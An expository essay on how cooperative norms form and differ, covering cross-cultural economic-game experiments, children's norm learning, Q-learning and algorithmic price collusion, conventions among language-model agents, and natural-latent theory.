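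Whom people punished explains much of the difference in contributions between cities. Players everywhere punished those who contributed less than they did, and the amount of this punishment differed only slightly between cities. But some players also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens. Contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

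If high and low contributors expect the same number of deduction points, punishment gives nobody a reason to contribute, and a player still gains 0.6 by withholding a token. In most cities, low contributors gave more after being punished, but they responded less where antisocial punishment was common.

The students in Athens who punished cooperators seem to have been taking revenge rather than enforcing a rule against generosity. Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. In these groups, retaliation seems to have prevented a rule of contributing from taking hold. Boyd and Richerson's theory does allow for a rule against generosity, because punishment can stabilise a harmful rule as easily as a useful one. But in most cities, people who contributed more received less antisocial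 punishment, which is the opposite of what such a rule would require.

### The same everyday game or different ones

The differences between societies could have two sources. People might face similar problems in daily life but have settled on different equilibria, just as fishers with sites worth 8 and 6 could adopt either fixed plots or daily swaps. Or they might face different problems, like fishers with sites worth 14 and 6, who couldn't sustain fixed plots.

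The link between offers and the payoffs to cooperation suggests that offers differ partly because societies face different problems. A whaler needs a crew, so he could lose his living if he treats people unfairly, while a Machiguenga family can mostly manage alone. The Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs differ deeply in culture and history, but both herd animals in Mongolia, and their average offers were 35% and 36%.

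Institutions could have a similar effect. Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was stronger and where people disapproved more of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Where people can't rely on the police and courts, a reputation for retaliating may protect them. But countries with strong legal systems differ from others in many other ways, so this doesn't show that better courts would reduce revenge.

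Neighbouring groups provide the best evidence for different equilibria. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, often meet and intermarry. They ranked almost identically for markets and cooperation, so the equation predicts offers of about 31% from both, but the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. The same researcher ran the game for both groups and paired players at random, so both faced the same chance of refusal. He also invited everyone to a *minga*, a communal work party, so differences in how he presented the game are unlikely to explain the gap.

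Only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua made offers, so this comparison needs some caution, but the pattern among the Tsimane is similar. A person's village predicted their behaviour better than anything else the researchers measured, while the village's distance from the nearest market town did not predict it.

Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in the smaller ones, even though people often move between camps. Sharing might matter more in larger camps, or people might adopt the habits of whatever camp they join. Following the same people as they moved would help distinguish these explanations, especially if their offers changed before their circumstances had changed much.

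Even then, the two explanations wouldn't be entirely separate, because a group's norms can change the problems it faces. The Lamalera depend on cooperation because they hunt whales in large crews, but they might not be able to keep those crews together without rules for sharing the catch. Henrich and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether social structure shapes offers or the other way round. Most likely, circumstances make some norms easier to sustain, and local history influences which of these a group adopts.

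### Rules that players bring from home

Binmore objects to treating these experiments as evidence about what people ultimately want. He thinks inexperienced players start with whatever social norm the game reminds them of, and that the norm survives because it is an equilibrium of the repeated game they play in daily life. A one-shot experiment would then show how people apply that norm to a situation that is new to them.

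When an anthropologist described the public-goods game to her Orma assistants, they immediately recognised it as a *harambee*, a collection for something like a school or road. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players contributed more in the game. Wealth made no difference to players' offers in the ultimatum game, which they didn't associate with a harambee. The players therefore seem to have followed the rule for a harambee rather than a general tendency to be generous.

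This objection is serious if the aim is to measure altruism. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether societies have different norms, because the rules people bring to the game are then what is being measured. But it does make societies harder to compare. The ultimatum game might remind the Lamalera of dividing a whale and the Au of receiving a burdensome gift, so their responses could differ even if both societies had the same rules for whales and the same rules for gifts.

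Differences in experimental method probably explain less of the variation in offers. Henrich used the same instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and their average offers were 26%, 34% and 48% respectively. Among students, raising the stakes up to 25-fold changed offers by only one or two percentage points.

Binmore also argues that players adapt as they gain experience. In one public-goods experiment he cites, where players met new partners each time, about 90% were contributing nothing by the end of ten rounds. The results from the 16 cities partly support him. Without punishment, contributions fell almost everywhere, so experience weakened whatever rules people started with.

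With punishment, contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-contributing cities was almost twice as large as without it. So experience didn't make players from different cities behave alike when they could punish one another. They also seem to have arrived with different expectations, since people in cities where antisocial punishment later became common contributed less even in the first round, before they had seen anyone use it.

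### How children come to follow local norms

If societies differ because their members learn different norms, young children in different places should be more alike than adults. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) tested this in eight societies. Adults chose between a generous and a selfish option in a dictator game. They also watched videos presenting different norms and said which norm they thought was most correct.

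Adults were more likely to be generous in societies where more people thought generosity was correct. House and Silk's *How to become good* adds that other people's opinions predicted a person's choice separately from the person's own opinion. This fits Bicchieri's view that people follow norms partly because of what they think others approve of.

More than 800 children aged 4 to 17 each watched one of the videos before making their own choice. Their responsiveness to the norm in the video developed similarly across the societies. At around 8 to 10, they began responding more strongly to norms. Their generosity also began to differ between societies at about that age, as they became more like the adults around them, according to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019). A shared ability to learn norms may therefore make societies less alike, because children use it to learn whatever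 the local adults think is right.

Children understand some norms long before this. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes research in which three-year-olds saw an adult use an object "correctly" just once, then protested when someone used it differently. It also mentions German children aged 6 to 9 who shared more when told to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. They evidently knew a rule that they didn't always follow.

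Punishment also seems to develop at similar ages in different societies. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. According to the study's supplementary material, children began punishing on behalf of others in middle childhood, and this developed similarly in all six societies. Children therefore start punishing selfishness towards others at about the age when their own generosity begins to differ between societies.

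## What learning algorithms and language-model populations settle on

A learning algorithm can start without a norm, unlike a child, who grows up among adults who already follow one. Researchers can also run the algorithm thousands of times from different starting points. If learning itself favoured a particular norm, most of these runs should end with that norm.

### Learners that stay where they start

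Much of this research uses *Q-learning*, in which a player keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted payoff from making move a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. In a repeated game, the situation is what happened in the last few rounds. After each round, the player corrects the entry for the move just made:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + γ × [r + δ × (best estimate in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

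Here r is the payoff from that round and γ is a small step size. The player usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

Suppose two players remember only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. These estimates fit a pair of grim-trigger players and a pair of constant defectors:

| Last round | Grim: cooperate | Grim: defect | Constant defection: cooperate | Constant defection: defect |
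|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 30 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Anything else | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

If a grim player experiments by defecting after mutual cooperation, the payoff is 5 and the best estimate in the next situation is 10, discounted to 9. Subtracting the current estimate of 14 makes the bracket zero, so the estimate doesn't change. A constant defector's estimate for cooperating is also already correct, so experimenting changes neither player's table.

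Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a general version of this for players who learn independently and remember a limited number of rounds. Their result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria that are *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates gets a lower payoff. If the players' estimates start close enough to those of such an equilibrium, and they update them in small enough steps, then with high probability their preferred moves never change.

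Such equilibria can approximate nearly every payoff that the folk theorem allows, so nearly all of those payoffs are learnable. The lopsided rule that lets Row exploit Column every second round is learnable at δ = 0.9 if the players remember two rounds. Which norm a pair settles on can depend entirely on its starting estimates. The theorem doesn't show what happens to players who start far from every equilibrium, or guarantee that they will settle.

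Luck during early experiments can have a similar effect. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, study firms that start with every estimate at zero, experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, if two players happen to cooperate in every experimental round, their estimate for cooperating rises above zero, while their estimate for defecting stays at zero because they never tried it. They keep cooperating after the experiments end, although neither has learned to punish a defection. If they had defected in every experimental round, they would have kept defecting. Chica and colleagues prove that firms have some minimum chance of locking in a high price this way, and that the same argument applies to the competitive price.

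### Learners that experiment more when they do badly

Learning can select a norm if players experiment in a particular way. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, describe players who repeat four steps:

1. Each player has a belief about how the others respond to each situation, and adopts a strategy that is nearly the best reply to it.
2. Everyone keeps the same strategy for many rounds and records what happens.
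3. Some players then test whether their belief fits the record. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random.
4. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it but occasionally draws a new one anyway. The chance of this is ξ raised to the power f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the player's payoff and f is an increasing function.

Players who earn more therefore experiment less. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f(V) is simply the player's average points per round. At δ = 0.9, the player who does worst under each rule experiments this often:

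| Rule | Lowest average payoff | Chance of experimenting after a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperation | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Taking turns | 2.37 | 1 in 55,000 |
| Row exploits Column every second round | 1.58 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Constant defection | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The player who earns least is the most likely to upset an arrangement, so arrangements last longest when the worst-off player does as well as possible. Wang and Wu prove that, as experiments and testing errors become rarer, players spend almost all their time near equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V). In the prisoner's dilemma, this favours steady cooperation.

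Occasional mistakes led the ten hunters described earlier to hunt hare, because a mistake was equally likely whatever they were hunting. Two of Wang and Wu's players would face the same payoffs and differ only in how they experiment, but they would hunt stag in the long run, because they experiment much less when they get 4 each than when they get 2.

The model also predicts whether players will settle on fixed plots or daily swaps in the fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6. The lower of the two players' payoffs is 6 with fixed plots and about 7 with swaps, so the model predicts swaps. If Ann's rule for experimenting counts each of her points as half a point, while Bob's rule stays the same, her score is 3.5 under swaps and 4 if she always has the better site. Bob's score is higher than hers in both cases, so the model now predicts fixed plots, with the better site going to Ann because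 she is harder to satisfy.

This narrows the outcomes more than simplicity or renegotiation does, though it still doesn't determine which fisher has the better site on the first day of swapping. Convergence may also take a very long time, since the players have to happen on suitable beliefs and the theorem concerns very rare experiments. Players converge only if they all experiment in this way, whereas many pricing algorithms reduce their experiments on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well they are doing.

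### How the pace of learning changes the outcome

How fast players learn can determine whether they cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 players who repeatedly adjust their strategies in whatever direction raises their own payoff fastest. A *learning rate* determines how much each player changes its strategy at each step.

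The simulations use a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: *reciprocity*, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and *forgiveness*, the chance of cooperating after the partner defects. If a partner's reciprocity exceeds their forgiveness by r, each additional act of cooperation loses the player c and brings back rb on average, so cooperating more is worthwhile only if r is greater than c/b. In the main simulations c/b is 1/2. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, which exceeds this threshold, while constant defection and constant cooperation both have an r of 0.

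The players start with random strategies, which on average reward cooperation no more than defection. They then go through these stages:

1. **Forgiveness collapses.** Everyone becomes less forgiving, and the fast learners become less reciprocal too. Some slow learners are still highly reciprocal by the time most others defect. From then on they lose little reciprocity, because players who rarely meet cooperation have little to gain by changing how they respond to it.
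2. **Nobody forgives.** Only reciprocity is still changing, and the population's future depends on how many highly reciprocal players remain.
3. **The population goes one way or the other.** With enough reciprocal players, everyone moves towards tit-for-tat and then becomes more forgiving. Otherwise everyone ends up defecting.
4. **Cooperation settles.** The cooperative population approaches generous tit-for-tat, forgiving about half of all defections. At that point r equals c/b, so nobody can gain by changing strategy.

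When all the players had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it reached generous tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the rates at the second stage. Populations whose rates had varied still became cooperative after switching to equal, sufficiently low rates, and populations whose rates had been equal still ended in defection after switching to varied ones. This is good evidence that varied rates matter because they preserve some reciprocal players through the collapse.

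Varied rates also helped populations recover after the researchers disturbed the strategies of some players. Populations with varied rates returned to high reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while populations with equal rates did so in none of their 500. Small random errors in learning also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, but they didn't do the same for an isolated pair.

Learning can also favour a wasteful form of cooperation. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, and both players restart whenever their moves differ. This resembles a world where cheats can find a new partner. Cooperation then has to begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, which a cheat must repeat.

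With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opening hazing period of two rounds is enough to deter very patient cheats, as it was for the simple machines that defected before cooperating. But Russell and colleagues find that populations are more likely to settle on longer hazing periods.

The reason is easiest to see among very patient players. Someone who waits two rounds before cooperating loses a point to a constant defector in every third round, while someone who waits five rounds loses a point only in every sixth. Among constant defectors, the first type spreads only if it makes up more than a third of the population, while the second needs just over a ninth. But the norm that is easier to reach is also less productive. At δ = 0.9, two players who wait five rounds average 2.18, compared with 2.62 for two who wait two rounds.

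### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

When competing sellers cooperate, buyers pay higher prices. In the earlier example of two firms, the price would rise from 4 in the one-shot equilibrium to 6 if the firms shared the largest possible profit. Wang and Wu prove that identical firms using their learning method can get arbitrarily close to this outcome, given enough patience and memory and sufficiently accurate monitoring.

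In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices well above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices rose again. They concluded that the programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish undercutting, which would be a clear case of algorithms discovering the kind of enforcement that folk theorems describe.

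Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same pattern. On average, prices were two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximises joint profit. But when they stopped the learning and examined the programs' strategies, the apparent punishment looked quite different:

- When they forced one program to raise its price, the other usually responded by cutting its own, just as it did after an undercut.
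- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so their return after an undercut isn't evidence of punishment.
- Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average.

The prices stayed high because the programs never tried the deviations that would have been profitable, much as some players keep cooperating because they have never tried defecting. Two learners can therefore reach the payoffs of a cooperative equilibrium without learning the strategies that would sustain one.

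*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests newer algorithms that learn about a whole range of prices from each observation, instead of correcting one table entry at a time. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning, though that would still take almost six years if prices changed every hour. In 36% of the tests, the programs' punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the possible gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. This is better evidence of deterrence than a price that falls and recovers, but it doesn't show whether a longer deviation would be profitable, as it was against most of the Q-learning programs.

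*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes pricing methods that produce high prices without sophisticated learning or learned threats. For evidence from outside simulations, Frick cites research on German petrol stations. Mean margins there rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one station did. This suggests that the algorithms' effects on each other matter, but we can't tell from margins alone whether they had learned to punish.

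### Conventions among language models

Language models can adjust to one another during a game by responding to a written record of earlier rounds. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave groups of 24 copies of the same model a version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had used with people. In each round, two agents each chose a letter from the same set of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included the results of its last five rounds but didn't mention a larger group.

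All four models tested developed a convention shared by the whole group, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though all the letters were worth the same, and the favourites differed from model to model.

This bias could appear even when a model had no initial preference. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time in its first round. After failing with M and then Q, it returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. M gained an advantage as agents built up a history.

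Two populations of this model would therefore probably both adopt M without any contact. Signalling theory gave no reason to expect them to converge on a specific convention. But this convergence comes from a quirk of the model, not from the agents' situation, so it isn't evidence of a natural abstraction.

The strength of a convention also depended on the model. In the experiments with people, a committed minority had to be about 25% of a group to overturn an established name. Among the language models, the required share ranged from 2% to 67%, and favoured names were harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed minority. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

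Games in which players are tempted to overuse a shared resource are closer to the problem of cooperation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents built on seven language models share a stock of fish. The agents decided how much effort to put into fishing and could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. They also saw how others were doing and voted on a rule written in ordinary language. Nobody told them how their payoffs worked, so they had to learn from the results.

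When fish were plentiful, groups using DeepSeek-R1 adjusted their fishing effort and often lasted close to the 50-round limit. Groups using GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 adopted more cautious rules, changed them less and typically lasted about 30 rounds. When fish reproduced slowly, groups using smaller models collapsed early, whether the agents began with selfish or altruistic beliefs.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' norms were within each group. Models from the same company gave similar results, and the choice of model mattered more than the agents' initial beliefs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each company's training methods affect its models in a consistent way. This is plausible, but only two companies had more than one model in the comparison. Two groups could also agree internally to the same degree while following different rules. *Large language models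 converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise reports differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models.

Language models also have focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions previously put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked simply to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on cultural associations and the models tended to choose the middle option.

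More reasoning didn't help. One model often produced long arguments and then chose the first item on its list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so this was a poor way to match a partner who saw the items in a different order. The result counts against the idea that better reasoners will automatically find the same solution.

All these models learned from human writing, including writing about norms and games, so agreement among them is weak evidence that independent learners would converge.

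### When separately trained agents meet

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether pricing programs that had learned to cooperate with one partner would also cooperate with a new one. They paired programs from separate training runs and prevented further learning. Prices had averaged 67% of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximises joint profit among the original partners, but averaged only 13% of the way among the new ones. The game and the learning method were the same in every run, but each program had learned to respond to its original partner's behaviour rather than learning a general way to cooperate.

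Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test in which the programs could keep learning. The new pairs' profits also fell sharply at first but partly recovered after tens of thousands of periods. Programs can therefore form a new convention, but the firms lose profit in the meantime.

Researchers had already noticed the problem in games where everyone wants the same outcome. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a solution called *other-play*. To adapt their example, suppose two agents each choose one of ten buoys. Nine look the same, and the agents earn 10 each if both choose the same one. The tenth looks different, and they earn 9 each if both choose it. Agents that train together can settle on any of the nine, but two agents from separate pairs will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 1.1. Other-play shuffles the labels of the identical buoys during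 training, so agents can't coordinate by label. They learn to choose the tenth buoy and earn 9 with any partner trained the same way.

This in effect teaches agents to look for a focal point that doesn't depend on a shared history. It works less well when the agents' interests conflict. In 2021 Julian Stastny and colleagues described agents that cooperated with their training partners but often failed to cooperate with agents from other training runs, because they had learned different ideas of what was fair.

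The fishing game shows how much agents can lose this way. Suppose Ann has learned to keep the better site, worth 8, and Bob has learned to swap sites every day. On half the days they both fish the better site and get 4 each, so Ann averages 6 and Bob 5. If both had followed the same one of these rules, they would have earned a total of 14 a day. If each has learned to keep the better site for themselves, they get only 4 each. Punishing each other for what each sees as a breach would make matters worse.

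Newer work suggests ways to make conventions easier to transfer. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices survived a change of partner if each program could remember only its own last price. But a program that can't see its rival's price can't punish the rival for cutting prices, so this restriction makes high prices easier to transfer by giving up the means of enforcing them.

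Aharon and colleagues found that language models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. A mixed set of models matched more often when asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, and then did at least as well as the human participants. The instruction presumably helped because all the models knew a good deal about human culture, so it would not help agents that had never learned about it.

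## What is shared: the set of equilibria, the logic of enforcement, or particular norms

The pricing programs that failed to keep prices high with new partners had learned to respond to one particular partner. To cooperate with strangers, a learner needs knowledge that remains true in a new group. It could know which arrangements can last in a given situation, how groups enforce their rules, or what those rules are. Any of these might be the natural abstraction that cooperating agents supposedly share, but a newcomer would learn very different things from each.

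### When two observers must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea of a natural abstraction an exact form. Suppose Ann and Bob watch two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about both parts but may explain them in different terms. A *latent variable*, Λ, is something they don't observe directly but use to explain what they see. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

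- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas that has settled down comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in any region of the container, and once you know it, the exact state of the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict their state in a distant one.

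Suppose Ann's concept is a natural latent, and Bob uses a different concept that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that anyone who knows the value of Bob's concept can work out the value of Ann's. The value of Ann's concept can be worked out from either part of the world, so it is information the two parts share, and Bob's concept has to account for all the information they share.

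The converse is also true. Bob could use a full record of either X₁ or X₂ as his concept, because each trivially meets the mediation condition. So Ann can be sure of translating her concept into Bob's only if she could recover her concept from each record, which is the redundancy condition.

With many small parts, we can ask instead whether any large enough share of them reveals the variable. We learn little about a loaded die's bias from one roll, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate. The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with one bit for the result of a fair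 toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

These results don't guarantee that a natural latent exists in a given case. In the comments on an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, a reviewer says it is an open question which kinds of environment and agent give rise to many of them. The theorem also concerns what observers can understand, not what they want, so two thieves could agree perfectly about a village's rules and still want to break them.

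### Two villages that divide their catch differently

Wentworth and Lorell don't analyse cooperative norms, so the following example is an application of their conditions and not one of their results.

Suppose people in two villages fish in pairs. In the northern village, partners divide the catch equally, while in the southern village the boat's owner takes two-thirds. People follow the local rule nine times out of ten, and exceptions occur independently. A visitor who knows only that each village has one of these rules initially considers both equally likely.

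Within the northern village, the rule is a good approximation to a natural latent. Before the visitor knows the rule, seeing one equal division raises the chance that the next will be equal from 50% to 82%. Once she knows it, the chance is 90% whatever she has just seen, so the mediation condition holds. She can also recover the rule from almost any batch of encounters. If she guesses the rule from the majority of five divisions, she will be wrong less than 1% of the time, and with eleven divisions, about once in 3,400 times.

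But if the villages chose their rules independently, she learns nothing about the southern village by watching the northern one. After a thousand equal divisions in the north, the chance that southerners divide equally is still 50%. If the villages had been in contact and there were an 80% chance that one had copied the other, knowing the northern rule would raise the chance of finding it in the south to 90%.

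Two observers in the same village should therefore be able to agree on its rule, while learners who grew up in different villages may know different rules. Even observers in the same place can disagree if exceptions are common or if they see different kinds of encounters. This may be why two ethnographers reached opposite conclusions about whether the Navajo had to repay favours.

Here is how the three candidates do when the visitor compares the two villages:

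| Candidate | Does it account for everything the villages have in common? | Can she learn it from either village? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and patience, which fix the set of equilibria | Yes, if the villages have no contact or shared history | Partly |
| The logic of enforcement | No, since similar fish and boats could also make them alike | Yes |
| A village's particular rule | No, for the same reason | Only from the village that has it |

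None of them fully meets both conditions. A reader's example in the comments on *Natural Latents* suggests what to do. Three boxes contain the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only two contain the same proportion of chocolate ones. A commenter proposed separating size from flavour and looking for a common variable in size alone. The visitor could similarly separate how villages enforce their rules from what the rules require.

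This makes it easier to find something in common, perhaps too easy. The discussion gives the example of a collection of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. With enough freedom to choose which features to compare, we could probably find some statistical connection among them, though they don't form a useful category. A feature that all norms share is therefore worth learning only if it helps to predict something else.

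### What the set of equilibria would tell a newcomer

Two learners who knew the payoffs and the discount factor, δ, could in principle calculate the same set of equilibria, whatever norms they had grown up with. The visitor would find this harder because, although she could measure catches and the cost of boats in either village, she could infer only a minimum level of patience from people's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation would show that δ is at least 1/2, but turn-taking would show only that it is at least 1/4.

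A more serious objection is that this set doesn't distinguish cooperation from exploitation, because it includes the lopsided rule under which Row exploits Column every second round. Defining cooperation as any outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection wouldn't help, because even Column prefers the lopsided rule. Requiring the highest total payoff would exclude that rule, but it assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. It also wouldn't distinguish between fixed plots and daily swaps in the fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6.

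The set of equilibria is useful to a newcomer because it rules out arrangements that cannot last, although it isn't meant to identify fair ones. If two fishing sites are worth 14 and 6, she can predict that patient, self-interested fishers won't keep fixed plots, even if everyone does so where she comes from. She also knows that an unfair rule can be stable, so she won't expect the people it harms to abandon it on their own.

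### The inequality behind every stable rule

Suppose that breaking a rule gains someone *g* points now and costs them an average of *L* points in every later round. The total later loss is *L* × (δ + δ² + δ³ + ...), or δ*L*/(1 − δ). The person has no reason to break the rule if this is at least as large as the gain, which means that

(1 − δ) × *g* ≤ δ × *L*.

This is the enforcement logic in its general form. At δ = 0.9, it gives the following results for rules backed by permanent defection:

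| Rule, and the player most tempted to break it | Gain now | Later loss per round | (1 − δ) × gain | δ × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperation, either player | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Taking turns, the player who has to give | 1 | 1.63 | 0.1 | 1.47 |
| Row exploits Column every second round, Column | 2 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

All three satisfy the inequality, including the unfair one. Constant defection also satisfies it, since a player who cooperates alone gains nothing, so a learner who knew only the inequality couldn't tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

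The visitor already knows that both villages' rules satisfy the inequality, because every stable rule does. The inequality is still informative about a particular village because it connects quantities that vary. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcement as offsetting the benefits of non-compliance, which requires some way to detect violations. If people notice a breach with probability *d*, the expected later loss falls to *d* × *L*. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation then lasts as long as people notice at least one breach in nine. The lopsided rule requires them to notice more than half of Column's breaches, because Column has so little to lose.

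The inequality therefore predicts that people who live under an exploitative rule will need to be watched more closely than equally patient people who do not. It also implies that a newcomer should find out what counts as a breach, who would notice it and what the offender would lose. If a village can no longer see its fishing grounds from the shore, she can expect harsher penalties or more theft.

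Real arrangements can last for a while without satisfying the inequality. Most of the Q-learning programs that kept prices high could have profited from some deviation but had never tried it. The inequality describes what deters players who understand their options, so it is less reliable for learners who don't.

### Learning to punish before learning to comply

An experiment with artificial agents suggests that learners can pick up enforcement as a general skill. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 neural networks, which learned by trial and error. Eight at a time moved around a simulated world with plenty of berries, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point,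 and the delay made it hard to learn which kind had done the harm.

The agents could also fire a beam at one another, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- **No rules.** Agents could eat any berry, and punishing someone always lost points.
- **An important rule.** The poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever hit that agent with the beam gained 15 points overall.
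- **An added "silly" rule.** A harmless berry was also taboo, and eating it had the same social consequences.

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of taboos, but never without rules. Groups with taboos also eventually earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. More surprisingly, groups with the extra taboo earned the most during the middle of training. In a comparison of 15 populations under each set of taboos, this advantage was statistically significant in the fourth and fifth of ten training periods, after correcting for the ten comparisons.

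The order in which agents learned helps explain this. They first stopped punishing agents who had done nothing wrong, then became better at punishing offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. An agent punishes every offence the same way, by finding the marked offender and aiming the beam, but to comply it has to recognise each forbidden berry. The silly rule gave agents more offenders to practise on, so they became reliable punishers sooner, and because of that punishment, others learned sooner to avoid the poison.

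With one taboo, populations that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in a sample of 15. When Köster and colleagues placed single agents in an empty room with a marked agent, those trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent more readily.

This is good evidence that practice with one rule can help a group enforce another, but the researchers made the transfer easy by supplying the taboos and the reward for punishing, and by making offenders look the same whichever taboo they had broken. An agent that moved to a world with a different sign of guilt might have to relearn much of the skill. The agents also learned to punish whatever the group marked as wrong, so the same skill could enforce a harmful rule.

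People may learn in a different order. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. Familiar behaviour makes people feel good and unfamiliar behaviour makes them uncomfortable, so even people with no idea of deterrence may be unfriendly to someone who breaks a norm.

### How newcomers could work out the local rules

Since a newcomer can't bring the right rules from home, it helps to be able to infer them quickly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that assume the others around them share some set of norms, without knowing which. An agent that sees others act against their apparent interests takes this as evidence of a norm, using Bayes' rule:

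P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm).

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against picking apples on other people's land. She expects people to walk past a ripe apple there 90% of the time if the rule exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing five people walk past, she should be about 93% sure that the rule exists.

In the experiments, one newcomer watched three experienced agents in a simulated world with apple trees, a river that became polluted, and marked territories. The experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as keeping off others' apples and having designated cleaners clear the river. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms. When the experienced agents followed all five, the newcomer had learned 83% of them after 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment alone needed millions of steps.

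But only 32% of the norms a newcomer believed in were real. For instance, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so newcomers never saw agents move about at that level and inferred that moving was forbidden. Newcomers also tended to miss a real obligation for farmers to pay their cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

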